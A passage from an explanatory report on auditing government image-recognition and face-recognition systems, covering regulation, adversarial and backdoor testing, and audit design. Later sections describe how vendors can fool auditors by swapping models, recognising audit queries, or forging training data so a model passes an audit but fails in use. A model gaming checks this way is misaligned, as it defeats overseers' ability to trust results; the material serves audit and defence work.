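The laboratory also left out the people who check the candidates, although the Home Office relies on them as its main safeguard. The government asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. It reported in November 2026.

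Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence and required further enquiries, and that some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

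Users had also searched with blurred pictures and pictures containing several faces. The laboratory's volunteers supplied nothing like these, so its accuracy figures don't cover them.

The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). CaraComp sells face-comparison software, but it attributes these figures to the inspectorate. The company also reports that police did not always log their searches, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why.

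Missing logs make the government's original question very hard to answer. Wilding and Boffey write that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. That is weak reassurance if some forces can't say which people a match led them to investigate.

The inspection still found that some investigators didn't know the rule behind the human checks, which the Home Office had described as safeguards that had "always been in place". No test of the algorithm could have found this, because the score would have been the same whether or not officers followed the rule.

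### Data protection audits and British law

The ICO audits police forces against data protection law. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes how the regulator examined searches of stored images at Leicestershire Police. Essex Police had paused its live face recognition before the ICO's audit because the force had found possible problems with accuracy and bias. The ICO made 107 recommendations across five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The recommendations covered checks on accuracy and bias and how long forces keep images. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that compliance was better for live face recognition than for searches of stored images.

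These audits can expose weaknesses that an attacker might use, such as poor control over who can add a photograph. But checking that a police force complies with every rule on keeping images does not test whether someone could fool its software by wearing glasses with a printed pattern.

British law requires some testing, and a police force that buys face recognition software can't rely only on the vendor's assurance that it is fair. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the equality duty that applies to public authorities, because the force had never done enough to satisfy itself that its live face recognition software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The supplier had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court did not accept this as an excuse.

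No comparable ruling covers resistance to attack. The inspectors concluded that the lack of a comprehensive law on police face recognition made it harder for forces to know which safeguards they needed. A week before the inspection report was published, the government promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

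### What national audit offices ask

National audit offices check whether governments spend money properly and follow their own rules. The offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published a joint white paper, *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, in 2020 and have since revised it. It lists risks and possible audit questions for each stage of a project, from management and data through model development to everyday use. A spreadsheet helps auditors choose the questions they need.

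One of the white paper's main warnings is that developers tend to focus on a numerical measure of performance and neglect the law, transparency and fairness. This focus can also let an attack go unnoticed, because a backdoored model may be very accurate on clean images. The white paper's questions about data can help an auditor trace poisoned images to their source, but they are much less useful against evasion.

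The Netherlands Court of Audit published a more detailed framework in 2021. It covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, ethics, and general IT controls such as access rights and the handling of software changes. In 2022, the court applied it to nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using. Three met all the basic requirements. The other six, including the police's system for predicting where crimes would occur, had problems that ranged from poor control over the algorithm's performance to possible bias and unauthorised access.

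Unauthorised access matters for poisoning and backdoors because a former contractor who can still log in could replace a model file, however good the original training data was. An auditor can find this fault in an afternoon by comparing the list of accounts with the list of current staff, whereas searching the replaced model for an unknown trigger might take days and still miss it.

An IT check covers only the audited organisation's own systems. A city may protect a model file perfectly after downloading it from someone who had planted a backdoor in it. Comparing the file's hash with the publisher's wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because the publisher's copy contains it too.

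Public auditors have reasons to concentrate on controls and records. They examine tax systems and benefit payments as well as camera systems, and they can't hire a specialist in adversarial attacks for every case. Their reports also go to parliaments, which can act more easily on a finding that nobody was responsible for a system than on a finding that its robust accuracy is 44%.

### German proposals for auditable systems

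German proposals address attacks more directly. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) produced *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2021) with the association of Germany's technical inspection companies and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute. The white paper discusses adversarial and poisoning attacks alongside ordinary failures, and concludes that the available methods can't yet support a general audit of complex AI systems.

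It proposes restricting the task so that an audit becomes possible. For example, a camera that inspects parts on a factory line, in fixed light and at a fixed distance, has far fewer situations to cover than one on a car. It also proposes paying for research until auditors can handle open environments. Restricting the task seems more useful to a public body today, because it can write the restrictions into a contract.

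A second white paper, in 2022, introduced a "certification readiness matrix", a grid of the stages of a system's life against properties such as security, robustness and performance. Each combination gets a score for how ready it is for an audit. An image classifier might score high for measuring performance during evaluation and low for detecting poisoned data during training, and a single overall grade would hide the low score.

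The BSI's AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue, published in 2021, also contains criteria that outside auditors can already apply to AI sold as an online service. The criteria on security and robustness include testing both the learning process, where poisoning occurs, and the finished model, where evasion occurs. A buyer would learn more about attacks from an accountant-style assurance report on these criteria than from a certificate for general IT security, but would still have to read which attacks the provider tried and how strong they were.

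### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, technical measures must prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)" and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion. The article also covers tampering with pre-trained components, which is a danger for anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model.

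The article sets no perturbation budget, no minimum robust accuracy and no required set of attacks. The phrase "where appropriate" also lets developers argue that a particular attack isn't a realistic threat to their product. This is sensible in principle, since a faint digital perturbation may be irrelevant to a roadside camera, but it lets two developers both claim to comply after testing against very different attackers.

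Article 13 also requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that a user can expect. Article 10 covers how training data is managed, including how the developer collected it and where it came from. A buyer can therefore ask for the results of the attack tests behind a robustness claim and for the origin of the training images.

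These duties don't cover every public use of image recognition. The Act treats searches that identify people at a distance, such as a police search of a photograph gallery, as high-risk. It exempts biometric systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, so a passport gate may not be covered even though people have a strong incentive to attack it.

The Act also requires no outside examination for most of the high-risk uses it lists, and the provider assesses its own system. The provider of a biometric system may do this only if it has fully applied the official European standards. Otherwise an outside body must assess the system. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, that body is the public authority that supervises the market. Finished standards would make the requirements clearer, but they would also let more biometric providers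 skip the outside assessment.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include police face searches, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, such as machinery, that already have their own safety laws.

Slow progress on standards was one reason for the delay. The European Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish them by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, dealt with quality management, and the drafts on robustness and cybersecurity were further behind.

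International standards cover only part of what an audit needs. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to assess a neural network's robustness with formal methods, such as passing ranges of values through the network. It helps a tester calculate certified accuracy, but a public body still has to decide what accuracy is good enough for its own cameras.

### Federal testing rules in the United States

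US federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people, or on safety. Some police uses of biometric identification are presumed to qualify. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, and must stop using high-impact systems that don't comply.

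Before using such a system, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect its expected use and write an impact assessment. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, including for harm to its performance and security, and provide human oversight and a way for people to appeal. The memorandum does not require agencies to run a particular adversarial attack or search for backdoors. An agency could do both as part of its testing, or it could measure only clean accuracy on realistic images.

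Under the memorandum, an agency that can't get a vendor's code, weights or data can query the service and study its outputs, or give the vendor test images and collect the results. With queries, the agency can run score-based attacks such as Square Attack if the service reveals its scores and the contract permits thousands of requests. The usual forms of trigger inversion need gradients, so queries are not enough for them. Sending test images to the vendor is a weaker check than querying, because the vendor runs the software and could use a different version from the one it sells.

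An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, for instance when complying would obstruct critical operations. The rules also don't apply to city and county police forces, the main customers for roadside cameras such as Flock's, because they cover only federal agencies. Residents who want to know whether anyone has tested their local cameras against attacks therefore depend on state law, the city's contract or the vendor's goodwill.

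## Combining accuracy and adversarial tests in one audit

Attack tests take time and specialist skill, and few of the rules on public image recognition require a particular one. An auditor who wants to add them to an ordinary accuracy audit has to justify the expense. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Clean accuracy describes only images like those in the test set.
2. Some people would gain if the system made an error.
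3. Laboratory attacks indicate what those people could do.
4. The result could change a decision about the system.

If all four are true of a system, an audit that measures only clean accuracy leaves out something the buyer needs to know.

### Which premises hold

Accuracy on clean inputs can be a poor guide to resistance to attack. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested 12 programs that judge from a picture whether a live person is in front of the camera, without asking the user to do anything. Eight stayed within the department's limit for rejecting genuine users, but only one stayed within its limit for accepting fakes, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

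Whether anyone gains from an error depends on how the system is used. Suppose a city requires landlords to upload a photograph of the smoke alarm in each flat, and a classifier labels every photograph "alarm" or "no alarm". A landlord who hasn't fitted any alarms saves money if the classifier labels a bare ceiling "alarm". Almost nobody gains if a camera that counts cyclists misses one, so the auditor of that camera can reasonably spend the budget on testing its accuracy in fog and darkness instead of on adversarial tests.

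An attack test is also pointless if the city will keep the classifier whatever the result. Before testing starts, the auditor should ask the city to write down what it would do at each level of robust accuracy, such as buying the system, having staff check more photographs, or rejecting it. DHS similarly set its limits in advance.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

The premise about laboratory attacks is the most disputed. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that companies have therefore not made adversarial defences a priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. In their study of phishing pages, described earlier, most of the pages that confused the detector were unlike anything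 in its training data.

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. The researchers report that both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field.

A working system also has more parts than its model. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones block high-volume attacks, including those that need many queries, before most of the deep learning runs. The sender gets no immediate answer to learn from. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a 2026 paper on detecting network intruders, likewise argues that outsiders can't see a deployed model's gradients and that simple blind changes are more practical.

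This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that gradient attacks are rare. Apruzzese and colleagues concede on their conference poster that real attackers may compute gradients and that nobody can yet prove it. A faint perturbation that gets past an upload filter leaves the picture looking normal, so the attack would probably never be recorded in an incident database. Talluri also lists the lack of field studies of attacks on working systems as a gap in robustness research.

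An attacker needs only one image that works, but an auditor needs to know how badly the classifier can fail within a given perturbation budget, and using gradients is usually the most efficient way to find out. If the alarm classifier withstands a well-run white-box attack, a landlord without access to the model will probably fail within the same budget. However, the landlord doesn't have to stay within that budget, and could upload a photograph of somebody else's alarm.

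The objection is therefore valid against an audit that runs only gradient attacks. It is a good reason to try simple tricks first and to test the whole system, but not to leave out gradient attacks.

### The order of the tests

Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, divide an audit into planning, fieldwork and reporting, and tried the procedure in two organisations. For an image classifier, the planning and fieldwork could run in this order:

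| Step | What the auditor does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Lists who gains from which error and what they can change | Staff and documents |
| Clean accuracy | Measures errors by group, class and threshold | Queries |
| Corruption | Repeats the test with blur, poor light and compression | Queries |
| Attacks | Tries cheap tricks, then query attacks, then gradient attacks and certificates | Queries, then weights |
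| Data and backdoors | Traces training images to their sources and searches for triggers | Training records and weights |
| Identity | Confirms that the deployed model is the tested one | The deployed system |

The audit should start with the threat model because it determines which images to attack. A landlord has no reason to alter a photograph that shows an alarm, so the attacks should start from photographs of bare ceilings. He submits a file, so he can change individual pixels. If he sees only "accepted" or "rejected" and may try three times a day, attacks that need hundreds of queries are impractical unless he has many accounts.

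The audit next measures accuracy on clean images, because every later figure needs a baseline at the same decision threshold. Otherwise, vendors can choose thresholds that make their results look better. NIST avoids this in its tests of fake-face detectors by fixing one error rate at 1% and reporting the other, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*.

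Running the cheapest attacks first can save money. If cropped pictures already fool the classifier most of the time, the city may reject the classifier without paying for an adaptive attack, which is designed for that specific classifier. If the cheap attacks fail, the auditor moves on to AutoAttack and an adaptive attack. The report should give a result for each level of attack, so that the city can see how much effort a successful attack takes.

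Checking a sample of training records isn't enough to rule out poisoning. If an auditor picks 300 of 50,000 training images at random and finds a proper source for each, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the images lack one. But 1% is 500 images, and the patch backdoor described earlier needed only 250. A program that checks the hash and supplier of every image avoids this sampling problem, though it can't show that a recorded supplier was honest.

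### What limited access rules out

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) set out which tests each kind of access allows. With queries alone, an auditor can use test sets, hand-made attacks, transfer attacks and gradient-free searches. Gradient attacks and the study of a network's internal signals require more access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues conclude that black-box methods are unreliable for finding adversarial inputs and backdoors.

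An auditor with all of a model's weights but no training records can search for a trigger but can't find out who supplied a suspicious image. Casper and colleagues call access to training data, source code and internal test results "outside-the-box" access, and treat it as separate from access to the weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box testing, partly because its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. This is a good reason to test the live service as well as the model's weights. A file of weights may not include the program that compresses each upload, and compression can weaken a perturbation. The auditor should run the same images through the file and the live service, then investigate any differences.

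Vendors worry that white-box audits will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests on the vendor's servers without copying the weights, or having them work at the vendor's offices under confidentiality agreements. As a precedent for on-site visits, they cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. Remote access is probably cheaper, but the auditor has to trust the vendor about which model is running.

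### Passing an audit with a different model

A vendor can pass an audit with one model and serve its customers another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), which studies paid language-model services, lists possible substitutes, including a smaller model, a compressed copy and a retrained variant. With image classifiers, a vendor might submit a hardened network for the attack tests but serve an ordinary one, which makes fewer mistakes on clean images and so draws fewer complaints.

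The vendor could also switch models for only some requests, which *API-TAIL* (2026) calls partial substitution. Suppose 5% of photographs go to a substitute that disagrees with the audited model on one image in ten. Each check image then has a 0.5% chance of revealing the switch, so the auditor would need about 600 images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one different answer.

A vendor that can recognise the audit's images can change its answers to them without changing the model. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then deleted the advertisements those searches would find. They calculate that in a fairness audit of 400 queries, split evenly between two groups, changing two answers can hide a gap that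 exceeds the limit by one percentage point.

One countermeasure is to include canaries, queries whose unaltered answers the auditor already knows. If the vendor changes m of n answers and can't recognise the k canaries, the chance of catching it is:

1 − (1 − m/n)^k

With 20 canaries, the auditor has about a 10% chance of catching a vendor that changes two answers in 400, but an 85% chance if it changes 90 in 1,000. Godinot and colleagues make the vendor label a much larger set of queries and use cryptography to hide which ones count. The queries that count are harder to hide in an attack test, because Square Attack sends thousands of nearly identical pictures. The auditor should run such attacks on a copy that the vendor can't alter.

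A vendor can also build a model to pass an audit. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, made a model that scored over 99% on the audit data but under 30% on fresh data from the same source. They did this by forging the training data to suit an audit set they knew in advance. Proving that the deployed model is the audited one wouldn't help, because the vendor deploys the same model that passed. The remedy is to have the vendor commit to a model before the auditor collects the test images.

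The vendor can commit to one version of the classifier by giving the auditor a hash of the weights, the code that prepares each image and the decision threshold. If the city runs the classifier on its own computers, staff can recompute the hash at any time. If the vendor runs it, the city has only the vendor's word that the hashed files are the ones in use.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues address this with secure hardware, a sealed environment inside a processor that signs a record of which model it is running. Their prototype ran a language model with 8 billion weights at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), versus $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. They expect better hardware to cut the overhead to about five times. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says the computation needed effectively limits such audits to a few critical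 systems. An image classifier is often hundreds of times smaller than that language model, so the cost may be acceptable for a few thousand photographs a week. However, the city still has to trust the hardware's maker.

Checking outputs alone takes less work but is less reliable. *CertClaim* (2026), a paper on coding services, finds that existing checks either flag honest providers who made permitted changes or miss models derived from the one claimed. A contract should therefore list the changes a vendor may make without a new audit, such as storing weights in a different number format.

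### A worked example

Suppose the auditor tests the alarm classifier on 1,000 photographs and uses the same perturbation budget for the attacks and the certificates.

| Measure | Correct out of 1,000 | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 940 (94%) | ±1.5 points |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 880 (88%) | ±2.0 points |
| Accuracy under attack | 610 (61%) | ±3.0 points |
| Certified accuracy | 420 (42%) | ±3.1 points |

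Robust accuracy on these photographs is therefore between 42% and 61%, with 190 photographs undecided.

Suppose landlords upload 100,000 photographs a year and alter 1% of them. The classifier makes 5,940 errors on the unaltered photographs (99,000 × 6%) and 390 on the altered ones (1,000 × 39%). That is 6,330 errors in total, or an overall error rate of 6.33%, compared with 6% if nobody attacked. Even if attackers succeeded on every image without a certificate, the rate would be only 6.52%.

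A manager who tracks only the overall rate could easily underestimate the harm from attacks. Many of the ordinary errors only require a landlord to send another photograph, while a successful attack leaves tenants without an alarm in a flat the city has approved. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an average ordinary error, attacks cause about 87% of the total harm.

The figure of 390 also assumes that attackers start from photographs like those in the test set, but only pictures without an alarm are worth attacking. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 test photographs show no alarm, and the classifier withstands the attack on 50 of those and on 560 of the other 800. Accuracy under attack is still 61%, but a landlord without an alarm succeeds 75% of the time, so the city would wrongly approve 750 flats a year.

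Corruption could cause more errors than attacks do. If a fifth of the ordinary photographs are dark or blurred, and the classifier labels them with the 88% accuracy measured above, it makes 1,188 extra errors a year. The attacks in the original calculation add only 330, not counting the 60 attacked photographs that the classifier would have mislabelled anyway. Better instructions for taking the photograph might prevent more errors than a hardened network would, though not the same errors.

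Averaging the four percentages into one score would be a mistake. The average here is 71.25%, and a classifier that scored 99%, 98%, 50% and 38% would have the same average. That classifier would make only 1,490 errors a year but let through 500 attacks instead of 390. The city might prefer either classifier, depending on how much harm a successful attack does.

The average also has no clear meaning, because accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are upper and lower bounds on the same quantity. The average would rise with a better proof or fall with a better attack, even if the classifier didn't change.

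None of these four figures covers backdoors, because random photographs rarely contain a trigger. If another classifier labelled all 1,000 photographs correctly, we could say with 95% confidence that its error rate on similar photographs was below about 0.3%, but a landlord who knew of a trigger could still fool it every time. The report should list backdoor checks separately, with the methods used and the kinds of trigger they can find.

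### Robustness by demographic group

An audit of a system that examines people needs attack results for each demographic group, as well as clean accuracy, because attackers choose whom to impersonate. In DHS's test of software that matches selfies to identity documents, the median system's false match rate was 11 times as high when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Only seven of 16 systems had acceptable rates for such impostors. Someone using a stolen passport would look for one whose owner resembles them, so a test that pairs people at random understates the risk.

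Backdoors can also affect groups unequally. *FIDA* (2026) describes an attack on face analysis whose triggers include eyebrow appearance, lip colour, glasses and facial hair. The attack's success rate varied across five race groups. People who already have one of these features could also set off the trigger by accident, though *FIDA* doesn't measure how often. An auditor who suspects a particular feature could compare error rates for people with and without it.

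Comparing groups takes many images. With 100 attacked images from a group and an accuracy of 61%, the margin of error is nearly 10 points. Estimating the difference between two groups to within 5 points takes about 730 images from each. The auditor should also use the same amount of computation to attack each image, or the group that received the stronger attack will look less robust than it is.

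### Human review

People can notice some attacks. Panebianco et al. (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, showed people clean and attacked images and asked how altered each one seemed. More than half rated the changes made by Square Attack and another black-box attack "very much visible". But participants were asked to look for alterations, which a busy clerk may not do. Participants who had never heard of adversarial examples were also more suspicious overall, and office staff with the same tendency could reject unaltered photographs.

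Reviewers can catch an attack only if they see the image. If they see only photographs the classifier is unsure about, an attack that produces a confident "alarm" will never reach them. If they instead check a random 5% of approvals and notice half of the altered photographs they see, they would catch about 10 of the 390 successful attacks.

An audit should therefore test the classifier and its reviewers together. With the managers' permission, the auditor can slip altered photographs into the normal queue and count how many get through and how many unaltered ones the staff reject.

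### A commercial and a government assessment

Advai, a company that sells robustness testing, has published accounts of its work in government and OECD catalogues. Its *Robustness Assessment of a Facial Verification System Against Adversarial Attacks* reports biases involving beards, glasses and sex-based features. The account gives no attack success rate, perturbation budget or number of images, so readers can't tell how robust the system was. Advai has a commercial interest in showing that its tests find problems and that its advice fixes them.

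Advai's *Assurance of Computer Vision AI in the Security Industry* sensibly recommends testing for both natural damage and adversarial perturbations. But it also calls adversarial testing a reliable way to assess robustness to natural damage. Hesse and colleagues found no link between the two kinds of robustness, so a buyer shouldn't accept one test as a substitute for the other.

The DHS test of live-face checks is a better example to follow because it reports the two kinds of error separately. According to Paravision (2026), one of the vendors, the test used 645 volunteers and three classes of attack, ranging from printouts to specialised hardware. Paravision's description doesn't mention patterns optimised against a particular model, so the test may not cover them. The table shows three of the 18 systems.

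| System | Genuine users rejected | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Paravision | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Idemia | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Identy.io | about 6% | 0% |

Identy.io's system did not meet the 5% limit for rejecting genuine users, while the other two systems met every limit. But an average of the two error rates would rank Identy.io ahead of Idemia.

The vendors emphasised what suited them. Identy.io's press release is headlined "Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance". IDEMIA Public Security (2026) claimed "unmatched spoof resistance", although both other systems accepted fewer attacks. IDEMIA revised its release a week later to refine the wording on attack detection, but kept that phrase.

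### What to publish and what to withhold

DHS hides vendors' names in its published results, so the public mostly learns the names of vendors that did well and announced it themselves. In the selfie-matching test, three systems failed to match genuine users more than half the time, and buyers can't tell which. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* raised the same concern about an earlier DHS test. Anonymity may persuade more vendors to take part, but a public body auditing a system it already uses doesn't have that reason to hide the name.

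The published report should include the threat model, the access the auditor had, and every accuracy figure with its margin of error, threshold and number of images. The auditor should also disclose who paid for the audit and which attacks they couldn't get working. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) proposes a trusted registry of models and audits. If the registry included each model's hash, a buyer could check whether an audit applied to the version on offer.

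At first, the auditor should not publish working altered images, trigger patterns or attack code for the deployed system. The vendor needs a few examples of each failure to fix the problem, and a deadline after which the auditor will publish a fuller account. Withholding the accuracy figures is harder to justify, because an attacker gains little from knowing that 39% of attacks succeed, while the public needs the number to judge the city's decision.

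The auditor should also keep the test images secret, even from the vendor, who could otherwise train on them. For *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), NIST tested 82 prototype fake-face detectors on images it kept secret. It still published results for each type of attack, which showed that every algorithm had high error rates on some types.

### When to retest

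An audit report should state what will trigger the next audit. Benbouzid and colleagues suggest auditing either on a regular schedule or after particular events, such as using the system in a new social context. Advai recommends reassessment whenever the model changes or new data comes in. For the alarm classifier, the city should also require a retest if the vendor changes how it compresses uploads, because the old attack results may no longer apply.

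Some changes require repeating only part of the audit. If the city raises the decision threshold, the auditor can recalculate clean accuracy from saved scores but has to rerun the attacks, which were designed for the old threshold. If researchers publish a stronger attack, the auditor can try it on only the photographs that the classifier still labeled correctly under the previous attacks. If it succeeds on 100 of those 610, accuracy under attack falls to 51%, while clean accuracy stays at 94% and certified accuracy at 42%.
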